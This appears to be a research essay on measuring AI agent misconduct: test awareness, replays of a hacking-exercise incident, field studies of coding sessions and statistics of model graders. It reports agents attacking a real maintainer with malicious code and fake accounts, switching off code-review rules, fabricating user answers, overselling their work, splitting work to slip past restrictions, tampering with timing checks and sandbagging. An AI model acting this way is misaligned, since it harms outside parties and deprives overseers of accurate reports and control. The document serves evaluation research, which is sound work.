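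A model's behavior can depend on signs of a test even if the model has no plan to fool the evaluator. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence, in which a model has merely overfitted to regularities in tests, from strategic dependence, in which it adjusts its behavior to pursue different aims in different settings. Strategic dependence is much more worrying for the future, but both kinds equally distort estimates of how often a behavior occurs today.

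### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

A staged moment could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the situation is real. The UK AI Security Institute had a chance to investigate this after an incident in July 2026. It had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

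In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it may have thought it was attacking part of the exercise.

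Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary and continues from it. They took such a summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model resume work without internet access, while another model imitated the tools. They ran 25 attempts at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

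Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts with 16 clarifications. When the researchers instead asked it directly about the situation, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that told it not to attack was much more effective, but it still attacked in three of 25 attempts.

These results count strongly against the innocent explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it sincerely thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90%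 of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files.

Mythos 5 might have noticed that the replays really were simulated and discounted the clarifications for that reason. Its answers to the direct questions make that less likely, but a model may reason differently in the middle of a task. The "continuing the attack" category also included preparing for an attack, so the 25 attempts weren't all equally serious.

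### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new scenarios, each a simulated hacking exercise in which the model could go after an outside party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
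|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs, although it identified a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*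 (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

The reasons in the table are some evidence of real improvement, since the newer Claude models mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But a model that suspected its ethics were being tested might write the same thing. The researchers read transcripts from the replays of the original incident and found that suspecting an alignment test generally led models not to attack. They think this may explain part of Opus 5.5's perfect record in those replays.

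GPT-5.5's score of 0% raises a different problem, which has little to do with evaluation awareness. The model held back mainly because an attack looked impractical, so its score doesn't show that it has scruples, and it might well attack where doing so was easier.

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to interpret. It never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own test, but it attempted delivery in 32% of these scenarios. In 89% of runs, its output correctly described the tool results as fabricated. If Astra was treating the scenarios as harmless, the 32% rate may overestimate how often it would attempt delivery on the real internet. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task, whether or not the targets existed.

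### Typical and maximum performance

Personnel psychologists have long known that people work differently when they know someone is assessing them. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) distinguishes what workers usually do (typical performance) from what they can do when they try their hardest (maximum performance). A measure captures maximum performance if workers know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to sustain the effort for only a short time.

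They measured supermarket cashiers' typical performance using checkout scanner records from ordinary shifts over several weeks. To measure maximum performance, they had cashiers process a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as possible. The correlation between the two measures of speed was only 0.14 for new cashiers and 0.32 for experienced ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the timed test could account for 2% and 10% of the variation in everyday speed, so a manager would have learned little from it about which cashiers were fast on a normal day.

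Staged moments, like the timed test, are short and often recognisable, but they differ in what counts as doing one's best. A cashier who tries harder gets faster, so a test of maximum performance overestimates everyday speed. But an agent may behave worse when it tries harder at a task, as when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project because it was so determined to complete an exercise. A model under test might be trying to look well behaved, get the highest score, or do what it thinks the graders want, and these aims can require opposite actions.

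Cashiers also know when they are at work, whereas a model has to infer whether its situation is real. A low correlation among cashiers is no reason to expect one among AI models. Sheahan and Carroll found that models ranked in almost exactly the same order in Petri's staged conversations as on ordinary chat prompts.

### Which way the bias runs

When a model recognises a test of its conduct and adjusts its behaviour to pass, the test will overstate its safety. This is the best-supported direction of bias, and it applies most to recent models that often mention alignment tests. A perfect score from such a model is weak evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

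When a model thinks its surroundings are fake and therefore harmless to damage, the test may overstate how dangerous it is. But this holds only if the model wouldn't make the same assumption in real use, and Mythos 5 made it about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model states that the environment is simulated. That seems right, though the exact rate of misconduct in such a test is less reliable than the fact that misconduct occurred.

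Real pivotal moments may also look like tests. GPT-5.2's detector flagged 5.4% of ordinary conversations, but an agent that finds a real email about its own shutdown has more reason to be suspicious than one fixing a spreadsheet. If the model in the earlier example mistook half of all real pivotal moments for tests, its real rate of misconduct would be 6% instead of 9.6%, which is closer to the test result of 2%. Nobody seems to have measured how often models make this mistake in actual use.

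The direction of the effect is unknown when a model both suspects a test and doubts that anything is real, as Astra may have done, when its reasoning doesn't reveal what it suspects, or when it misjudges what the graders want. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but would behave worse as a result, because it concludes that the right answer is always to follow instructions, including dangerous ones.

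Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty in routine stretches by replaying real conversations. They cannot do this for most pivotal moments, because stored conversations contain few real crises. They have to invent crises instead, and these are the scenarios a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

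## What ordinary agent sessions show, and how well they can be graded

In ordinary sessions the agent is doing real work for a real person, so there is no test for it to recognise. Several groups have searched large collections of coding sessions for misconduct. They all found some, though little of it was dramatic. One study found misconduct in about one session in fifty, while another found it in fewer than one run in 10,000.

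Much of this gap exists because the researchers counted different things in different people's sessions. Grading is also a problem because, when misconduct is rare, a grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

### Skipped checks and false reports

Much of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from 589 users, with about 2 million tool calls. The users had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves a transcript of each session alongside the code, and had agreed to make the transcripts public.

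These users aren't typical coding-agent users, because they are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The collection also leaves out sessions that went so badly that the user threw away all the agent's work, because the tool publishes a transcript only when the user saves some code. A model grader gave the sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the true average would be 59.

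*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the nonprofit lab Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions, roughly 5,000 from SWE-chat and 3,600 from Transluce's own work. The researchers looked for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without permission. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

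In one severe case, an agent had finished changes to a project that required another person to approve new code before it entered the main version. The agent told the user it was merging the code, then switched off the approval rule, merged, and switched the rule back on. The project automatically deployed the unreviewed code. In another session, an agent used a planning tool to ask the user sixteen questions, but the tool was broken and returned only blank answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

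Claude Opus 5 graded the transcripts using detailed written rules, which the researchers revised after checking its verdicts on a random sample of 100. For each case Claude Opus 5 called severe, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and decided whether to overturn the verdict. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions, and severe overselling appeared in 1.8% and 0.1%. Across both groups, the rate would be about 1.1% for each behavior. The study's summary gives a rate of about 2% for all 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone.

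Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review step, so the agent had nothing to evade. The 1.9% rate therefore depends partly on how many sessions required review. A company that requires review of every change would learn more from the rate among sessions with a review step, which would be higher.

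The agents' reasons were mostly mundane. They often skipped a check because they thought the change was too small to need one. In one session, the agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a full review process, decided the process was excessive for such a small fix, and went ahead without it. This kind of bad judgment matters in routine work, and it can happen without a threat to the agent or a hidden goal.

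### Failures that users noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' complaints to find failures in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, so the results are not fully independent of Transluce's. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

GPT-5.4 read each session and listed every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. It then reviewed the list and discarded episodes that the transcript didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

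In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. (An episode could fall into more than one category.) In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

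The 90.5% figure is less certain than it looks. When experts labeled the severity of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 agreed with them on only 64. If it had put 90 of the 100 in the "effort and trust" category, in line with its labels overall, the experts could have agreed on at most 64 of those. Even if they had put the other ten in that category too, their total would have been at most about 74. The remaining quarter of the episodes didn't necessarily do damage, since the experts may have considered many of them harmless or impossible to judge.

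Tang and colleagues also report that, of the problems that transcripts showed being fixed, 91.5% were fixed only after the developer complained. The figure is high partly because the study counted only episodes that involved a correction or complaint. The study would usually miss mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone noticed or that the developer repaired without comment. Like OpenAI's search for worsening moods, it would also miss a false report that the developer believed.

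In the study, the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. Because the total fell, the growing share doesn't necessarily mean that these problems became more common, but it suggests that developers have had more success in getting agents to write correct code than in getting them to follow instructions and report honestly.

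Baumann and colleagues also measured complaints and got a much higher figure. Users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it on 50% of their turns in Claude Code sessions, and on 44% of their turns across all sessions in the first release of *SWE-chat*. That release supplied about two-thirds of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions, in which they found only about five episodes per 100 user turns.

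So two studies of similar behavior in overlapping data produced figures that differ more than eightfold. Baumann and colleagues counted a user's change of mind as pushback, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues could treat several complaints about one problem as a single episode, and they discarded nearly half of the episodes they first found. Grading errors may also have contributed to the gap, because the small model that labeled pushback for the current SWE-chat figures agreed with experts only 79% of the time.

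### OpenAI's internal agents

The lowest rate comes from OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months, including the agents' reasoning. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were trying to provoke misconduct. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

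In one case, an agent that was denied access to something it needed tried to disguise what it was doing, partly by splitting the work into steps that would each look harmless. It then gave up and found a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. Changing them made such incidents less common but didn't eliminate them.

In a stranger case, a model was asked for the time hundreds of times in a row, apparently by an automated loop. It eventually began writing instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder where a computer keeps its login keys, without asking first. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate a user. Others suggested that the model was trying to stop the questions, although deleting login keys would be an unlikely way to do so.

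Whatever the cause, the situation was not consequential or tempting until the model made it so. An evaluator choosing pivotal moments would have had no reason to include the several-hundredth request for the time.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | Sessions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat | Any objection or interruption | 50% of user turns |
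| Tang and colleagues | SpecStory and early SWE-chat | Failures that developers objected to | 78 episodes per 100 sessions |
| Transluce | SWE-chat | Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of sessions |
| Transluce | Its own work | Severe monitor evasion | 0.0% of sessions |
| IT Brief UK | OpenAI's internal work | Alerts of moderate severity | At most about 0.01% of runs |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues counted misunderstandings that took a sentence to clear up, while OpenAI's monitor alerted staff only to cases above a certain severity. A long session also gives an agent more chances to misbehave than a short run.

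Transluce's two rates are the most useful comparison because they share a definition and a grader. Changing only the population reduced the rate from 1.9% to almost zero. The two groups may have differed in their projects, their choice of model or how often they required a review, and Transluce's figures don't show which of these differences mattered. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume the SWE-chat rate applies to its own staff.

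The threshold matters even within one company. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary internal tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior by both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra at least six times as often as moderate alerts occurred, though the models and methods differed.

The findings agree more on what goes wrong. In ordinary coding work, agents ignore instructions, skip checks and overstate what they have done. Scenarios about blackmail or resistance to shutdown don't measure any of these failures directly.

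### When false alarms outnumber real cases

All these rates depend on model graders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to test how well such graders work. The misconduct in it is mainly reward hacking, where the agent gets a good score by exploiting the task in a way its designers didn't intend, and sandbagging, where the agent deliberately does badly.

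METR set each grader's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could review. The best graders then caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Graders may do worse on real misconduct. METR's sandbagging examples came almost entirely from runs in which it had told a model to sabotage its work, and many were obvious. Graders sometimes missed even obvious cases. One agent that had to make a program faster tampered with the clock so that the program would appear to take a thousandth of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero. Current models are probably better graders than GPT-5, the best in the test, but an agent that is really trying to hide something may also be harder to catch.

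Suppose a grader catches 85% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. An evaluator uses it on 10,000 ordinary sessions, of which 1% contain misconduct:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 100 | 85 |
| No misconduct | 9,900 | 495 |
| All | 10,000 | 580 |

The grader flags 5.8% of sessions, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of its flags are correct. If the agent never misbehaved, the grader would still flag 5% of sessions. If the agent misbehaved twice as often, the grader would flag 6.6%. An evaluator who compared two models by their flag rates could easily miss that one misbehaved twice as often as the other.

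This is the main drawback of representative sampling, and highlight sampling largely avoids it. If an agent misbehaved in 20% of staged crises, the same grader would flag 21% of the crises, and 81% of those flags would be correct. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier with similar error rates to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. Because flaws were common, correcting for these errors changed the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

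Much better graders can still have this problem if the misconduct is rare enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If one view in a thousand is a violation and a grader wrongly flags just one harmless view in a thousand, about half of its flags will be wrong.

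For rare behaviors, then, avoiding false alarms usually matters more than catching every case, and Dobi and colleagues write their grader's instructions accordingly. Suppose a stricter grader caught only 60% of the bad sessions in the example but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 110 sessions, 60 of them correctly. The flagged rate of 1.1% would happen to be close to the true rate because the false alarms would roughly offset the missed cases.

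Transluce's grader seems to have been strict in this way. It flagged severe monitor evasion in at most one of the 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much more than 0.1%. If it was about as accurate on SWE-chat, false alarms can't explain most of the 1.9%. But sessions with complicated review rules are probably harder to grade, and SWE-chat may have had more of them.

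### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. The flagged sessions are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.8% − 5%) / (85% − 5%) = 1%, the true rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI graders.

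The correction works in the example because the false-alarm rate is known exactly. A small error in that rate can ruin the estimate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.2% |
| 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6% | −0.3% |

An error in the catch rate changes the estimate much less. If the evaluator thought the grader caught 75% of cases instead of 85%, the estimate would be 1.1%.

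Measuring the false-alarm rate requires checking how often the grader flags transcripts that people know to be harmless. MALT has 1,014 harmless runs that people have reviewed. Even with 1,000 runs, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which the correction increases to about 1.7. The evaluator could then say only that the true rate of harmful sessions was between zero and 2.7%. Having the grader read another million sessions wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 runs that people reviewed.

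In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval that included zero, so it couldn't support a headline claim. For another pair of conditions, changing seven of the 600 labels would have erased the difference.

If people are going to read 1,000 transcripts anyway, they may do better to pick them at random from ordinary traffic and count the misconduct themselves. With a true rate of 1%, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points instead of 1.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a method that combines this count with the grader's results:

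estimate = rate found by people + λ × (grader's rate on all sessions − grader's rate on the sessions people read)

If the people happened to read an unusually clean set of sessions, the grader would probably have flagged a smaller share of those than of the rest, and the second term would raise the estimate. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the grader in the example, even the best λ would reduce the margin of error by only about 6%, because so few of that grader's flags are real. The stricter grader's flags correlate more strongly with real misconduct (about 0.57 instead of 0.34), so the reduction would be about 18%.

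The correction is also unreliable when the catch rate isn't much higher than the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the small difference between them. If a grader caught 20% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless sessions, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate would change the estimate by more than six points. A catch rate that low is realistic. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, a model grader caught about a fifth of the defects. It flagged nothing in one part of the data, so no formula could recover the true rate there.

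This limits what we can conclude from the absence of top-level alerts at OpenAI. The company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI notes that the test was easier than real use in several ways. All this is some evidence that blatant scheming is rare among OpenAI's internal agents, but little evidence about how common subtle scheming is.

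The grader's accuracy also has to be measured on the same kind of sessions it grades. A catch rate measured on sabotage that METR requested may be too high for sabotage that nobody requested. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random part of each day's sample, so that they measure the grader's accuracy on the content it judges. They apply the correction only when it matters, for instance when the false-alarm rate is more than about a tenth of the flagged rate.

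### Reading what the grader passed

A better use of human time is to read both flagged and unflagged sessions, but at different rates. Suppose the evaluator's staff can read 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions in the example. They read all 580 flagged sessions and 420 randomly chosen unflagged ones. They confirm 85 real cases among the flagged sessions. Each case they find among the unflagged sessions counts as about 22, because they read about one in 22 of those, and the same weighting applies to pivotal and routine turns. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for reading 1,000 sessions at random. The staff don't need to know the grader's accuracy in advance, and a poor grader makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

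Only 15 bad sessions remain among the 9,420 that the grader passed, so staff who review 420 of the passed sessions will find no misconduct about half the time. That result wouldn't show that the grader missed nothing, because it is consistent with a misconduct rate of up to about 0.7%, or as many as 67 missed cases.

Most published studies check flagged cases much more thoroughly than unflagged ones. Transluce's second grader reviewed only cases that the first had rated severe. Tang and colleagues' second pass could remove episodes but not add any. To check for missed episodes, two people reread 30 sessions and gave the method's coverage an average score of 1.77 out of 2. This score is encouraging, but 30 sessions are too few to reveal a rare kind of failure.

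Checking the flagged cases is still valuable. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often listed an episode because the agent had departed from its idea of good behavior, even though the developer seemed happy. It also attributed failures to agents when those failures depended on files it couldn't see. But they used the same model for both passes, so some mistakes may have gone uncaught. Transluce's use of models from two companies is probably safer.

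Human judgment has limits too. Tang and colleagues' experts agreed about severity in only 71% of episodes, so the number of severe failures depends partly on which experts rate the episodes. METR estimates that about 6% of the MALT runs it presumes harmless, but hasn't reviewed by hand, are mislabeled. That error rate would make it impossible to measure a behavior that occurs 1% of the time, so METR tested its graders only on reviewed runs.

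Evaluators can detect some routine failures without model graders. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses. When agents wrote nearly all the code, the changes introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. Semgrep also raises false alarms, and a single rule accounted for a third of the weaknesses it found, but it applies the same rules to every line. A similar search could check whether an agent that reported passing tests had run them.

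### When one user supplies half the cases

Margins of error are usually calculated as if sessions were independent. Sessions from one user aren't, because they tend to involve the same project, instructions and habits. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions contained a failure when the previous session in the same project did, compared with 33.6% when the previous session didn't.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information this costs:

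effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sessions, m is the number from each user or project, and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same user or project. Tang and colleagues averaged 12.6 sessions per project, and their figures imply a correlation of about 0.18 between one session and the next. If all sessions from the same project were that similar, the 20,574 sessions would provide only as much information as about 6,600 independent ones. Sessions further apart are probably less similar, which would reduce the loss, but some projects contributed far more sessions than others, which would increase it.

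The effect on Transluce's result is more serious. If the SWE-chat sessions were independent, the rate of 1.9% would have a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3%. But about 45 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user. Without that user's transcripts, the rate would have been around 1%, well below the interval.

Evaluators can include this uncertainty by resampling whole users. They draw users at random, with replacement, until they have as many as before, and recalculate the rate from all of those users' sessions. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains 95% of the results. The user with 45 cases would be absent from about 37% of the draws, giving a rate near 1%, and would appear twice in about 18%, giving a rate near 2.8%. The interval would be several times as wide as the original.

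*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this approach with the correction for grading errors. To estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, the researchers took 10,000 draws. In each, they resampled the papers, keeping each paper's comparisons together, and varied the grader's assumed accuracy. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty from both sampling and grading. Studies of agent misconduct could use the same method, resampling users instead of papers.

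Collecting more sessions from the same people does little to narrow such an interval. If the correlation between sessions from the same user is 0.18, then 5,000 sessions from 50 users would be equivalent to only about 270 independent sessions, so one session from each of 500 users would be more informative.

Clustering matters less to a company that samples sessions at random from all its own traffic and only wants to know last month's rate. If one customer caused half of last month's misconduct, that customer's sessions should still count toward the rate. But a company that uses the rate to forecast next month's has to allow for that customer leaving or a similar one arriving.

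## Failures spread over a long run

Steps within a run also depend on one another, because each one starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind. A failure can therefore build up over many steps without being visible in any one of them. Suppose an agent is working on a program that has to respond within one second, and twenty times it raises the speed test's current limit by 5%, each time for a plausible reason. The limit ends up at 2.65 seconds. A grader who judged each step separately would see a small change with a sensible explanation, and might well pass all twenty.

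An evaluator who tested only pivotal moments would miss this. So would one who sampled single responses at random, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this sort in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had missed. When a restriction blocked it, the model often kept looking for a way around and sometimes found one. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model.

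Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden or asking the user to approve it if it is sensitive. OpenAI concluded that this isn't enough for runs that last hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the agent should continue.

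OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training the model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer. A short test would be unlikely to reveal this problem, even if it offered a very tempting choice, because the instructions would still be recent.

OpenAI writes that, to be most useful, an evaluation "should reflect the distribution and horizon length of ...". This is the argument for representative sampling, extended to the length of runs. But the new tests it describes are adversarial and based on failures it had seen, which makes them a form of highlight sampling from real work. OpenAI reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use.

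Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The account gives no rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the original failures affected one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

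### Counting by step or by run

A failure rate that looks tiny per step can be large per run. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step, independently of every other step, the chance that a 500-step run contains at least one incident is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39%

Steps in a real run aren't independent, and this can change the answer enormously. In every row of this table, 0.1% of all steps are bad, which is an average of half a bad step per run:

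| How the bad steps are distributed | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a run | 50% |
| Independently | 39% |
| In separate bursts of ten | about 5% |
| All in one run per thousand, where every step is bad | 0.1% |

An evaluator who samples single steps at random can measure the 0.1% very accurately, but needs complete runs to find out which row applies.

Dependence matters less if the 0.1% is the chance of a *first* lapse, meaning the chance of a lapse at a step when none has happened yet. If that rate is the same at every step and in every run, 39% of runs contain a lapse, no matter how many more follow the first. But the rate may change during a run. If it climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 0.5% at the last, perhaps because the agent is losing track of its instructions, 78% of runs will contain a lapse. Someone who tested only the first 50 steps would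 see little of the increase.

Counting by run also magnifies grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand would flag 39% of entirely harmless 500-step runs if its mistakes were independent.

Even a rate per run depends on which runs are included. In the hacking exercise that led to real attacks, Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. AISI's *Incident Report* counts them in 10 of 122 runs across all the models that attempted the exercise, or 8%. In both figures, a run with one unsanctioned action counts the same as a run with a hundred.

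### Emails from a simulated year of business

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how much the unit matters. It studies Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several AI agents, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each agent's score is its own profit. The agents set prices, order stock and email one another, and their instructions neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty.

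Li and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to coordinate retail prices or divide up the market, whether or not it had any effect. An agent-run is one model operating one business in one simulation.

| Unit | Total | Misaligned, or containing a misaligned email | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2,583 | about 325 | 12.6% |
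| Agent-run | 79 | 59 | 74.7% |
| Simulation | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The same data show both that seven emails in eight were fine and that three agents in four misbehaved. Li and colleagues compare their per-email rate of 12.6% with rates of 8.7% and 13.0% for two OpenAI models in tests designed to elicit covert rule-breaking, though they call the comparison indicative rather than direct. The comparison would look very different if they had used the rate per agent-run.

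The results also show dependence, with misaligned emails concentrated in some agent-runs. Agent-runs averaged about 33 emails. If every agent had sent 33, and each email had independently had a 12.6% chance of being misaligned, only about one of the 79 agent-runs would have had no misaligned emails, but 20 had none. This is partly because some agents wrote far fewer emails than others, and because the models' misalignment rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

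One misaligned email also seems to make others more likely. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the other party's previous five emails was misaligned, and the association with an agent's own earlier misconduct was similar. These are correlations, but the first remained when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself.

The 100% figure for simulations is the least informative of the three. Each simulation has about 129 emails, so even if only 3% of emails were misaligned, independently of one another, about 98% of simulations would contain at least one.

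Most of the misconduct had no pivotal moment. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims, typically that the sender had made a payment or a delivery. The agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Reasoning summaries were available for 131 of the false-claim emails, and none confirmed an intention to mislead. That fits carelessness better than strategy, although a summary can leave out an intention.

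The agent-run figure is less certain than the email figure because of grading errors. When a researcher labeled 50 emails by hand, the first-stage classifier wrongly flagged one of the 43 harmless ones and missed three of the seven misaligned ones. At a false-alarm rate of one in 43, an agent that sent 33 harmless emails would have a 54% chance of at least one false flag. The real problem may be smaller, because that rate is based on a single mistake and a program checked the factual claims against the simulator's records. Two other model judges put the share of misaligned emails at 11.5% and 10.4%.

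### Whether agents get worse as they go on

Li and colleagues expected misconduct to rise over the year, but the odds fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, which would leave them at about a quarter of their starting level by December. The agents may have tested one another early on and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies also removed some agents, but they can't fully explain the decline, because it appeared within individual agents too.

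Research on *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, has had mixed results. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents competing goals and found that all of them drifted more when they had to adapt over long periods under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models. The agent had to maximize profit for 30 steps while messages urged it to favor companies with low emissions. They measured drift as roughly the share of money in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models showed essentially no drift.

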